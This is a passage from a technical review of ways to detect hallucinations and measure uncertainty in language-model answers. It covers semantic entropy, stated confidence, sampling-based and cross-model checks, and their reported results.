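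Ten answers cost roughly ten times as much to generate as one, and a separate main answer adds to that. If the model always reasons before it replies, the user also pays for the reasoning each time. The comparisons add less. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but the algorithm compares each new answer with only one member of each existing group, so the split of six, three and one needs at most 22 comparisons. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) considers the delay from sampling 5 to 20 answers unacceptable for many applications, such as interactive agents. Its method trains a small add-on to predict the spread of meanings without sampling, but the add-on reads the model's internal states, which API users can't see.

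The number of answers also changes the score. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured semantic entropy for formal descriptions of what 161 programs should do. The average rose from 1.44 bits (a bit is about 0.69 nats) with 5 answers to 2.84 with 30 and 3.17 with 50. A threshold chosen for 5 answers would therefore flag far too many cases with 30.

*Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) tries to make scores comparable by dividing the entropy by the logarithm of the number of answers, so it always lies between 0 and 1. In the ten-answer example, this turns 0.90 into 0.39. But if a hundred answers split in the same proportions, the entropy stays at 0.90 and the adjusted score drops to 0.20, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. It is safer to use the same number of answers in the calibration set and in deployment.

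### Meanings that no answer expressed

Entropy rises with more samples because a small sample misses some of the meanings a model could produce. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) corrects for this with the Good–Turing estimate, which Kalai and Vempala applied to facts in training data. In the ten-answer example, one of the three meanings appears only once, so the estimated chance that the next answer has a new meaning is 10%. Dividing the three observed meanings by the remaining 90% gives an estimated total of $3/0.9 \approx 3.3$ meanings.

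A correction by the statisticians Chao and Shen, which *SENECA* (2026) describes, carries this over to the entropy. It shrinks each observed share by the same 10%, to $\tilde p_i = 0.9\,p_i$, and gives more weight to meanings that a sample of $n$ answers could easily have missed:

$$SE_{\text{CS}} = -\sum_i \frac{\tilde p_i \ln \tilde p_i}{1 - (1 - \tilde p_i)^n}.$$

In the example, the entropy rises from 0.90 to about 1.06 nats. If all ten answers have different meanings, the estimated chance of a new meaning is 100%, and the correction fails. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* proposes a hybrid method that also estimates the number of meanings from the eigenvalues of the similarity network. According to Pawar and colleagues, the method uses the larger of the two estimates. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) blends the two kinds of estimate more gradually and finds that most of the gains come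 at the smallest sample sizes.

None of these corrections helps when all the answers agree. No meaning appears only once, so the Good–Turing estimate of the probability of unseen meanings is zero, and the entropy stays at zero. On GPT-5.4, the hybrid changed the AUROC by no more than 0.01 on six of Pawar and colleagues' seven datasets. On the seventh, which had only 30 questions, it performed slightly worse than the uncorrected version.

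### Errors in grouping, and questions with several right answers

A grouping step can be too strict. Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and the model answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. These answers are consistent for a user who only wants the year. But the year doesn't entail the full date, so the algorithm put them in different groups and flagged a correct answer as a confabulation.

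Grouping can also be too loose. Pawar and colleagues turned each answer into a vector and grouped answers whose vectors were close enough. On their synthetic financial texts, which contain similar names and figures, all the answers formed a single group for 99% of the hallucinated questions. Some of their other results suggest that the method grouped answers with real differences, so the 99% figure may not mean that the models repeated the same falsehood nearly every time.

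Those results come from von Neumann entropy, which uses the same vectors but skips the grouping. It scales the matrix of similarities so that its eigenvalues add up to 1, then calculates their entropy as if they were probabilities. For the ten-answer example, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the entropy is again 0.90. When similarities are partial, it also registers small differences, such as a wrong digit that makes a long answer wrong but barely changes its vector. On GPT-5.4, it reached an AUROC of 0.75 on the financial texts and 0.77 on amounts read from handwritten cheques, where ordinary semantic entropy scored 0.49 and 0.50. The improvement wasn't dependable, however. With GPT-4.1-mini, von Neumann entropy scored only 0.47 and 0.58 on the same datasets.

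Even with perfect grouping, an ambiguous question can produce different answers that are all correct. AmbigQA includes a question about how many jury members there are in a criminal trial, and the accepted answers include 6, 7, 12 and 15 because the number depends on the jurisdiction. A model that gave these four answers equally often would have an entropy of 1.39 nats, well above the 0.90 of the ten-answer example, without making a mistake. If a wrapper cannot ask the user which jurisdiction they mean, it can at least show the different answers instead of only a warning.

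### Splitting long texts into claims

Two accurate biographies of the same person can differ in meaning because one describes her family and the other her career. If we compared whole texts, we would mistake this different choice of facts for uncertainty. Regenerating one sentence at a time has the same problem, since the new sentence may cover another part of her life.

SelfCheckGPT partly avoids this by checking each sentence against complete passages, though a single sentence can mix true and false information. Farquhar and colleagues went down to individual claims. Their procedure for a long answer is:

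1. A language model splits the text into factual claims.
2. For each claim, it writes questions to which the claim could be the answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times without seeing the text.
4. The wrapper calculates the semantic entropy of the three new answers together with the original claim.
5. It averages the entropy over all the questions about that claim.

If a biography says that someone was born in Leeds, one question might be where she was born. If three new answers are also "Leeds", the four answers, counting the original, have an entropy of 0. If all four are different cities, the entropy is 1.39. Four answers can produce only five entropy values, so one question gives a coarse score, and averaging over several questions makes it finer.

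Farquhar and colleagues tested this on biographies GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They labelled 150 claims by hand. The method was better at ranking true claims above false ones than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true. It also beat a more elaborate form of self-assessment, except that when the wrapper rejected the most doubtful 20% of claims, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with self-assessment.

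The number of model calls grows with the number of claims. A report with forty claims, two questions about each and three answers to each question needs 240 new answers, plus calls to split the text, write the questions and compare the meanings. SelfCheckGPT's best version needs fewer new texts but many comparisons. Its test passages averaged eight sentences, so checking one against 20 new passages took about 160 calls to a language model. Checking only the claims that would do harm if they were wrong, such as doses, dates and sums of money, takes fewer calls.

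## Can a model report how likely its own answer is to be right?

Asking a model how sure it is takes one more line in the prompt, whereas checking a long report by repeated questioning can take hundreds of model calls. However, the misconceptions behind a wrong answer may also distort the model's stated confidence. In Jadair's experiment with sports leagues, stated confidence had almost no relationship with accuracy. Other researchers have found stated confidence more informative, depending on the model, the task and how they asked.

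### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage, either with its answer or in a follow-up message. This is called verbalised confidence. Some prompts ask for a phrase instead. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model its earlier answer in a follow-up message and gives it ten phrases to choose from, ranging from "No chance" for 0–10% to "Almost certain" for 90–100%.

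A wrapper can also look for hedging, words such as "probably" or "might", and have a second model judge how certain the reply sounds.

Another option is to show the model its proposed answer and ask whether it is true. Kadavath and colleagues, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), used the probability the model gave to the word "True" as the score. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, in *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), couldn't see the token probabilities of most of the models they tested, so they estimated the probability of "True" by sampling. If the model replies "True" eight times out of ten, the score is 0.8.

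| Method | What the wrapper reads | Needs token probabilities | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage or phrase | the number or phrase | no | none, or one for a follow-up |
| Hedging | the wording of the reply | no | one, to the judging model |
| True-or-false follow-up, as Kadavath and colleagues used it | the probability of "True" | yes | one |
| True-or-false follow-up, text only | the share of "True" replies | no | several |

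### Why the early studies disagreed

Kadavath and colleagues worked mainly with models that had only been through pretraining, and found their probabilities well calibrated. Post-training can spoil that, as it did for GPT-4, so Tian and colleagues tested whether finished assistants could state better probabilities than the ones implied by their sampled answers. They used TriviaQA, school science questions (SciQ) and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These are the calibration errors for GPT-4, where lower is better:

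| Confidence score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten sampled answers that agree | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| Stated probability, one guess | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Stated probability, best of four guesses | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

In the last row, the prompt asks for four guesses with a probability for each, and the wrapper keeps the one with the highest probability. Tian and colleagues borrowed the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. Asking for step-by-step reasoning first did not help. When they tried the true-or-false follow-up on ChatGPT, it had a higher calibration error than simple agreement on all three datasets.

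The improvement was mostly in calibration. Tian and colleagues also tested ranking by measuring how accurate the accepted answers remain as a wrapper accepts more of them. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 scored 0.950 with agreement and 0.937 with a single stated probability. Stated confidence ranked the answers much better only on TruthfulQA, where it scored 0.622 against 0.462 for agreement.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023). The models they tested mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, as people do. On school mathematics problems, accuracy at each confidence level was far below the stated figure.

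The two teams differed in the models, tasks and prompts they used. Both tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, but Xiong and colleagues also tested the weaker GPT-3 and Vicuna 13B, and found that more capable models gave better confidence estimates. In Tian and colleagues' tests, Claude 1 was also much worse at this than GPT-4. Tian and colleagues asked for facts, while Xiong and colleagues set problems in arithmetic, counting, law and ethics. Xiong and colleagues got their overconfidence figures by asking for just an answer and a confidence level, whereas the best results in the table come from asking for several guesses.

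They also used different standards. Tian and colleagues tested whether stated confidence was better calibrated than sampled probabilities, while Xiong and colleagues tested whether it was well calibrated in absolute terms. On SciQ, GPT-4's stated confidence in a single guess had a calibration error of 0.201, which was slightly better than that of sampled probabilities but still poor.

Xiong and colleagues tried several prompts to reduce the overconfidence. For one, they asked the model to rate its confidence in each step of its reasoning and multiplied the ratings, so five steps at 95% gave 77%. Another had the model rate the answer in a fresh conversation, on the theory that people spot other people's mistakes more easily than their own. The right prompt could reduce calibration error a lot, but telling right answers from wrong ones from the ratings remained difficult, especially on questions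 that needed professional knowledge.

### Percentages and hedges in 80 models

The broadest comparison since then is by Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They gave 80 models the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro, which range from physics to law. In a single prompt, they asked each model for a short explanation, an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and hedged wording if it was unsure. They then deleted the number and had another model, Llama 4 Maverick, score how certain the remaining text sounded.

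Averaged over all 80 models, hedging beat both stated percentages and token probabilities by roughly 10% on calibration and on ranking. The individual results are less favourable to it. This selection runs from weak models to strong ones:

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error: percentage | Calibration error: hedging | AUROC: percentage | AUROC: hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (v0.1) | 26% | 0.677 | 0.341 | 0.495 | 0.760 |
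| Claude 3 Haiku | 42% | 0.498 | 0.397 | 0.525 | 0.649 |
| Grok 3 (beta) | 77% | 0.081 | 0.097 | 0.790 | 0.774 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.755 | 0.747 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 0.176 | 0.166 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 85% | 0.055 | 0.094 | 0.776 | 0.741 |

In the weak models, hedging is a much better signal of correctness than a stated percentage, but perhaps not because these models hedge well. Tao and colleagues found that small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty. The judging model tended to give those replies low confidence, and many were wrong, so it was partly detecting malformed replies. In the stronger models the two signals are about equally good, except in Grok 3 and DeepSeek, where the percentage is better.

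The prompt also told the models to hedge when unsure, so the experiment doesn't show that a "probably" in an ordinary chatbot reply carries the same information. Tao and colleagues checked the judging model only on a small set of invented sentences, such as one saying that someone believed it "highly likely" that their boss owned a blue car, but it ranked the phrases sensibly.

All the methods ranked answers better in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology, with a gap of more than 10% in AUROC for hedging. The second group of subjects depends more on recall, so this is a weakness for detecting hallucinated facts. Repeated sampling also worked better than hedging or percentages where Tao and colleagues tried it. With Qwen3-32B, agreement with ten further answers reached an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.705 for hedging and 0.689 for percentages.

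Whether stated confidence or token probabilities better predict correctness can depend on how the probabilities are read. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text that preceded the answer when they read its token probabilities. The average AUROC of the token probabilities was 0.568 after a bare question and 0.757 after the prompt that had produced the answer. Stated confidence averaged 0.702, so it did better than the token probabilities in the first case and worse in the second. The better method clearly changed in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Some of the conflict between published studies may therefore come from differences in how researchers read the probabilities.

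### Reasoning models

Models that reason before answering tend to report their confidence better. Tao and colleagues compared Qwen3 with and without reasoning, and found better calibration and ranking with reasoning at every size they compared. In the models they examined closely, reasoning cut the share of highly overconfident answers by more than 20%. With reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 matched or beat GPT-4.1 at estimating its own uncertainty, though it answered the questions less accurately.

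Stated confidence is still a poor guide to whether an answer is right, however. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sampled ten replies to each of a large set of mathematics problems from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 50%, and the wrong answers clustered at the same few high confidence values as the right ones.

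A developer can train a model to do better by rewarding honest confidence. One such reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $c$ is the stated confidence. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one −0.81. Stating 30% for the wrong answer would have limited the loss to −0.09. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward, its average confidence moved closer to its accuracy, but AUROC did not improve. On a harder set of problems its success rate dropped by 39.1% and its mean confidence by only 9.7%.

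They trace the failure to how reinforcement learning works. The model learns only from confidence values that it actually tries. If $\pi_i$ is the probability that it states value $i$, $u_i$ the expected reward for doing so and $J$ the average reward, then the training signal on that value is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the adjustable score behind $\pi_i$. A model that says 30% in one reply out of a thousand gets almost no push towards saying it more often, even when 30% would be right.

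Their remedy is to train the model on examples before the reinforcement learning. The developer samples 50 answers to each question and sets each answer's target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's mark, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one. The developer then uses equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the model learns to state low confidence. This improved both calibration and ranking with all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) describes a target that needs no marking because it uses agreement among sampled answers as the label. A model trained that way would presumably learn to state high confidence in any falsehood it repeats.

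An API user can't retrain the model but can choose when to ask how confident it is. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that before reasoning, the model can only estimate whether it can solve such a question, while after reasoning, it can rate the particular answer it reached. A wrapper needs the rating of the particular answer.

### Knowledge, or more predicted text?

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) offers a sceptical explanation for overconfidence. It argues that a model's stated confidence is just more generated text, because training teaches the model the phrases people use when they feel sure, but not how often those people are right. The clustering of stated confidences at 80%, 90% and 95% fits this explanation well.

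A model generates its confidence rating as text, just as it generates its answers, which are often right. A rating of "90%" is informative if the computation that produces it draws on something connected with the answer being correct. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), who all work at Google, looked for such a connection inside Google's open model Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a question and its own earlier answer, followed by a request for a confidence rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so its hidden state at the line break just after the answer cannot reflect the request.

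Researchers found a confidence signal in the model's hidden state at the line break after its answer. When they copied that hidden state from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence, the model's stated confidence dropped, even though the text of the question and answer was unchanged. Copying from another high-confidence question did not lower it. When they blocked the final position, where the rating appears, from directly using the question and answer, the rating barely changed. The model seems to form an assessment along with the answer and retrieve it later. The hidden state after the answer explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while six measures based on token probabilities explained only 10%.

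This is strong evidence against pure imitation of human phrasing, at least in the open models tested, but it doesn't make the assessment accurate. Gemma's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for its average token probability.

Kim and Kang tested the connection using text alone. They gave models different answers to the same question and had them write only the probability that each answer was correct. On average, correct answers got only 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong answers from another model. The two got the same confidence in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got more in 22%. When a model had originally answered wrongly, it gave its own wrong answer about as much confidence as the correct one. On TriviaQA, the standard form of a correct answer got 0.114 more confidence than an equally correct alternative, which is larger than the average gap between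 correct and wrong answers. Most of the models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and did not reason first, and larger ones may do better.

Models do assess their answers internally, but much of that assessment may reflect how familiar or plausible an answer looks. Training the same model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to certain questions, would help separate this from knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues did this to study accuracy. Researchers could ask a similar pair of chat models for their confidence. The questions' apparent difficulty would be the same for both, so if confidence fell along with accuracy in the second model, it would have to reflect what that model had learned. If accuracy fell but confidence didn't, the confidence would reflect only how hard such questions usually are.

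### BSDetector

If a self-report contains some information but not enough, a wrapper can combine it with agreement among answers. Chen and Mueller (2024), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Answers from any Language Model and Enhancing their Trustworthiness*, designed BSDetector to do this for any model that users reach through an API and whose training data they don't know. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers the question as usual, and this is the answer the user receives.
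2. The wrapper samples more answers and measures how well they agree with the first.
3. It shows the model the question and the first answer, and asks whether that answer is correct.
4. It combines the agreement and the model's review into one confidence score.

Suppose the final score is a weighted average, with 70% of the weight on agreement between samples and 30% on the model's review of its answer. If every sample states that Einstein failed mathematics, agreement is 1. If the model then marks the claim as incorrect on review, the score drops to 0.7, below the 1.0 for Paris as the capital of France. If only a fifth of the samples support an answer but the model marks it as correct on review, the score is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44, so a favorable review doesn't give an unstable answer a high score.

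Xiong and colleagues use a different combination, weighting each sampled answer by its stated confidence. If two sampled answers are 1912, with confidences of 90% and 80%, and a third is 1913, with 70%, then 1912 scores 1.7/2.4, or 0.71, instead of the 0.67 from counting alone. If every stated confidence is 90%, weighting gives the same result as counting. BSDetector's review uses a separate question, so it can still lower the score of an answer that every sample supports.

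Chen and Mueller report that BSDetector identified wrong answers from GPT-3 and ChatGPT more accurately than other ways of estimating uncertainty. Sampling several answers and returning the one with the highest score also improved accuracy without extra training. But both models are old, and the two signals are less independent than they appear. Kim and Kang's results suggest that a model reviewing its own mistake will often approve it.

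### Starting the answer with "I am not sure"

In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) start a second answer with "I am not sure but it could be" and let the model finish it, instead of asking for a confidence level. A classifier then compares the two answers. The more they contradict each other, the more likely the original is to be a hallucination. The method needs only one extra answer.

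They tested it on text-davinci-003, an old version of GPT-3, with two sets of questions. The baseline is the version of SelfCheckGPT that uses a classifier and eight extra samples.

| Method | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, NQ-open |
|---|---|---|
| "I am not sure but it could be" | 0.727 | 0.741 |
| "It must be" | 0.746 | 0.723 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.730 | 0.681 |

An expression of certainty exposed errors about as well as an expression of doubt, so the doubt itself can't be the cause. More likely, any unusual opening disturbs the model enough to change a weakly held answer. The opening "It must be" sometimes even led the model to refuse to answer. Asked for the profession of someone's elder brother, the model first said "Lawyer" (he was a boxer), but with the new opening it wrote that it must be impossible to answer without more information.

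In a sample of 1,000 HotpotQA questions that Joo and colleagues marked by hand, the model got 34.5% right. With "It must be", 82.8% of the right answers stayed the same, compared with 32.9% of the wrong ones. An unchanged answer was therefore right about 57% of the time, and a changed one about 12%. That makes a changed answer a good reason for distrust, but an unchanged one is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong on questions this hard. Joo and colleagues tried to detect wrong answers that stayed the same by measuring how much the token probabilities had shifted, but in most of their tests this did no better than chance.

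## Which false answers are repeated confidently, and can another model expose them?

About a third of the wrong answers in Joo and colleagues' hand-marked sample persisted when the opening words changed. Answers like these are confident errors, meaning false answers that a model gives consistently or with high confidence. Repeated sampling can't expose an error that appears in every sample.

Asking a model to review its own answer is also least useful for misconceptions. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) had three open models judge whether their own answers were correct. The judgements had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.74 on TriviaQA but only 0.53 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA, which tests for misconceptions.

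Misconceptions and outdated facts in the training text are sources of confident errors. In Zhou and colleagues' example, Qwen2.5-7B named Joe Biden as the US president, which was right when its training data ended. A false passage in the prompt or a systematic error in reasoning can have the same effect. For example, a model that always counts both the first and the last day will make every interval one day too long, however often the user asks. Post-training can also turn a guess into a fixed answer, as with the model that learns to always say 1912.

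### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Some confident errors concern facts that the model has learned. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for them in three steps:

1. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly every time in a plain prompt, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling.
2. They asked each question again in a different setting. One prompt began with a childlike request for help with a school project. Another described a test in which Bob, who only needs to pass, answers questions from the smarter Alice.
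3. When the model now answered wrongly, they checked whether its certainty was above a threshold.

They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

In the main results, between 10% and 40% of Mistral 7B's wrong answers were above the threshold. Llama and Gemma models behaved similarly, and Gemma's 27-billion-parameter version was no better than its 9-billion one. In one comparison, about 20% of the base Mistral model's wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, and about the same share had at least 0.9 in the version trained to follow instructions. More errors got through when the models abstained based on variation among sampled answers than when they abstained based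 on low token probability.

These are percentages of the errors on questions the model could otherwise answer, so they don't measure how common confident errors are overall. Simhi and colleagues deliberately left out cases like the Einstein story, where the model has learned the wrong answer. *HACK* (2025) likewise classifies hallucinations by knowledge and certainty as separate axes.

The child's request also produced confident errors, often on the same questions as the Alice and Bob prompt. For the instruction-trained Mistral on TriviaQA, the two prompts' sets of confident errors overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for random sets of its errors. This helps answer the objection that the Alice and Bob prompt invites mistakes by having the model play a mediocre student, since the child's request has no such character.

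Because the model answers these questions correctly in a plain prompt, a wrapper could catch many of the errors by removing the surrounding text and asking again. Repeating the original prompt would probably produce the same mistake.

### False passages in the prompt

Zhou and colleagues tested how a false passage affects a model's answers. They took questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions and sampled 15 answers to each under three conditions: with no passage, with a correct passage, and with a passage that GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten to include plausible falsehoods. The false passages covered 3,000 questions.

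When given correct passages, the models answered most questions correctly nearly every time. With false passages, they were consistently wrong, with accuracy clustered near zero. Without a passage, accuracy varied more across questions. Zhou and colleagues then looked at questions that a model usually got right until it saw the false passage. On these questions, the false passage tended to lower the models' token-level uncertainty, most strongly in Gemma 3 12B, whereas a careful reader would become less certain when a passage contradicted something they knew.

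The danger is greatest when a chatbot finds the passage through a web search and the user never reads it. A wrapper that controls the prompt could resubmit the question without the passage. If the answer changes, the passage affected it, but the change doesn't show which answer is right, because correct passages change answers too.

### Adding other models' answers

A second model that hasn't seen the passage, or that learned from different text, might give a different answer. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, turned this idea into a score. Let $r_1, \dots, r_n$ be the answers of the model under test, and $r^{(i)}_1, \dots, r^{(i)}_n$ those of comparison model $i$ out of $m$. If $s$ is the similarity in meaning between two answers, from 0 to 1, then

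$$AU = 1 - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r_j), \qquad TU = 1 - \frac{1}{m n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{k,j} s(r_k, r^{(i)}_j),$$

$$EU = TU - AU.$$

$AU$, which Hamidieh and colleagues call aleatoric uncertainty, is the disagreement among the tested model's own answers, and it is the same as Lin and colleagues' degree-based measure. $EU$, the epistemic part, is the extra disagreement with other models. Because $EU$ is defined as a difference, adding it to $AU$ cancels the term for the model's agreement with itself, so the total, $TU$, is the average disagreement between the tested model's answers and the other models' answers.

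The table applies the formula to hypothetical answers, with a similarity of 1 for the same meaning and 0 otherwise.

| Tested model's ten answers | Answers of four other models | AU | EU | TU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All say Einstein failed mathematics | Three models always deny it, one always repeats it | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All say Einstein failed mathematics | All four models always repeat it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
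| Split six, three and one | All match the six | 0.54 | −0.14 | 0.40 |
| Split six, three and one | All match the three | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.70 |

The other models expose the falsehood in the first row but not in the second. $EU$ is negative in the third row because the other models give the tested model's most common answer more consistently than the tested model does.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested the score on ten tasks: seven sets of questions, school mathematics, translation from German to English, and news summarisation. They used five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company. To keep the amount of computation equal, they compared two answers from each of the five models with ten answers from one. Hamidieh told MIT News, in *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, that they had tried more complicated ways to choose the models,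 but taking them from different companies worked best.

On average, $TU$ had a higher AUROC than $AU$ on all ten tasks, with the largest gains on HotpotQA (0.15), CoQA (0.14) and translation (0.13). With Mistral 7B as the tested model, $TU$ averaged 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best of the other methods. Among the 5% of cases with the lowest $AU$, wrong answers had significantly higher $EU$ than right ones, which is direct evidence that other models can expose some confident errors.

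Among larger commercial models tested on SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, but only from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The gain was also small on TruthfulQA. When the wrapper rejected the most uncertain fifth of answers, accuracy on the rest was 73% with $TU$ and 75% with $AU$, although $TU$ did better on average across all thresholds. On HotpotQA, the same cut gave 69% with $TU$ and 66% with $AU$. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the weak TruthfulQA results to questions with several valid answers, which make models disagree even when they are right. Misconceptions that all five models share would also weaken the score.

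### Models that make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
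| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. The two best models from different companies may therefore be less independent than a user expects. In one extreme case, models from Google and Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

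Models probably share some false answers because companies train them on much of the same public writing. A popular falsehood is common in all their datasets, so each model lowers its training loss by predicting it. Models should agree less often when they guess at facts they have never seen. If two models each guess a wrong date for someone's birthday at random, they have only a 1 in 364 chance of choosing the same one. A second model is therefore better at exposing a wrong guess that one model keeps repeating than a misconception that many people have written down.

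Kim and colleagues didn't measure the overlap in training text, so they can't show how much of the correlation it explains. Models may also choose the same wrong answer because it looks plausible, or because multiple-choice questions offer only a few options. A mistake in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to share an error. Models may agree less often on wrong free-text answers, since many more are possible.

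Shared errors can greatly reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose a model's repeated answers are right 80% of the time, and a second model agrees with 90% of the right ones. If the second model also repeats 5% of the wrong ones, an answer on which both agree is right with probability

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.05} \approx 0.99.$$

If it repeats 40% of the wrong ones, the probability is only 0.90, and disagreement catches 60% of the errors instead of 95%.

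The same problem affects a model that marks other models' answers using only its own knowledge. Kim and colleagues used the strongest model from each company as a judge, counting an answer as correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, partly because they marked shared errors as correct. They also underestimated stronger models, since a judge marks a correct answer wrong whenever its own answer is wrong.

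### Detectors that need only one answer

Two methods from 2026 avoid repeated sampling after training. The first, in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*, trains a small open model, the proxy, to imitate the black-box one. An engineer collects ten answers from the black-box model to each of 100 prompts and keeps the most consistent ones. The proxy learns to produce similar answers, while a second network learns to tell the proxy's answers from the originals. Training stops when the second network can no longer tell them apart.

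To check a new answer, the wrapper runs it through the proxy and reads the proxy's raw scores for possible tokens, which are available because the proxy is open. A token counts as unreliable if the proxy spreads its scores over many alternatives and gives little support to any of them. The answer's score is the average over its least reliable tokens. Training the proxy requires answers from the target model, but nobody has to mark them true or false.

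With GPT-4 as the target, the proxy averaged an AUROC of 0.732 on three sets of questions, while the strongest text-only baseline averaged about 0.620. AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve, rose from about 0.743 to 0.913. The reported gains of 18.2% in AUROC and 22.9% in AUPR are relative.

Most of the improvement may come from using a second model rather than from training it to imitate the first. On TruthfulQA, the proxy had an AUROC of 0.808, compared with 0.778 for the same small model without the imitation training and 0.661 for the strongest text-only baseline. A hundred prompts can't give the proxy GPT-4's knowledge of most subjects. Its scores probably depend largely on its own pretraining, which may have included the same widespread falsehoods.

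The second method needs labelled examples. Wilson and Akrout (2026), in *Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction*, treat an answer as a path. An embedding model turns each token into a vector, and the detector predicts each vector from the one before. It does this with two sets of equations, one fitted to accurate texts and the other to hallucinated ones. If $\epsilon_{c,k}$ and $\epsilon_{h,k}$ are their prediction errors at step $k$, the score is

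$$\Delta\mathcal{E} = \Big(\sum_k \epsilon_{h,k}^2\Big)^{1/2} - \Big(\sum_k \epsilon_{c,k}^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

A low score means that the equations for hallucinated text predict the path relatively well, so the detector flags the answer.

Wilson and Akrout fitted separate detectors for three datasets, using 2,000 labelled entries from HaluEval, 746 from FELM and 206 of the 238 biographies from the SelfCheckGPT experiment. With Llama 3 as the embedding model, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and false texts) was 99.3% on HaluEval's summaries but 68.4% on FELM, which covers subjects such as science and mathematics. GPT-4 scored 67.1% on FELM. The gap suggests that the HaluEval detector may partly be recognising the style of the false summaries. These accuracies are somewhat optimistic because Wilson and Akrout chose the threshold that gave the best result.

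On the biographies, the same detector scored 85.3% at finding inaccurate sentences. That is higher than the score of the weakest version of SelfCheckGPT, which Wilson and Akrout chose for comparison, but well below the best version's 93.4%.

Neither method depends on answers varying, so both could in principle flag a confident error. But they would have to find something unusual in its wording, and a popular misconception may be worded just like a popular fact.

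### Learning from true statements alone

The two methods use different training data, and Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, prove that the choice of data can matter in principle. Their detector has a list of possible worlds, each defined by the statements that are true in it, but doesn't know which one is real. It sees the real world's true statements one at a time, and every one eventually appears. It can also check whether a statement is true in a given world and whether the language model could produce it. To succeed, the detector must, after finitely many steps, settle permanently on the right answer about whether the model ever produces a falsehood.

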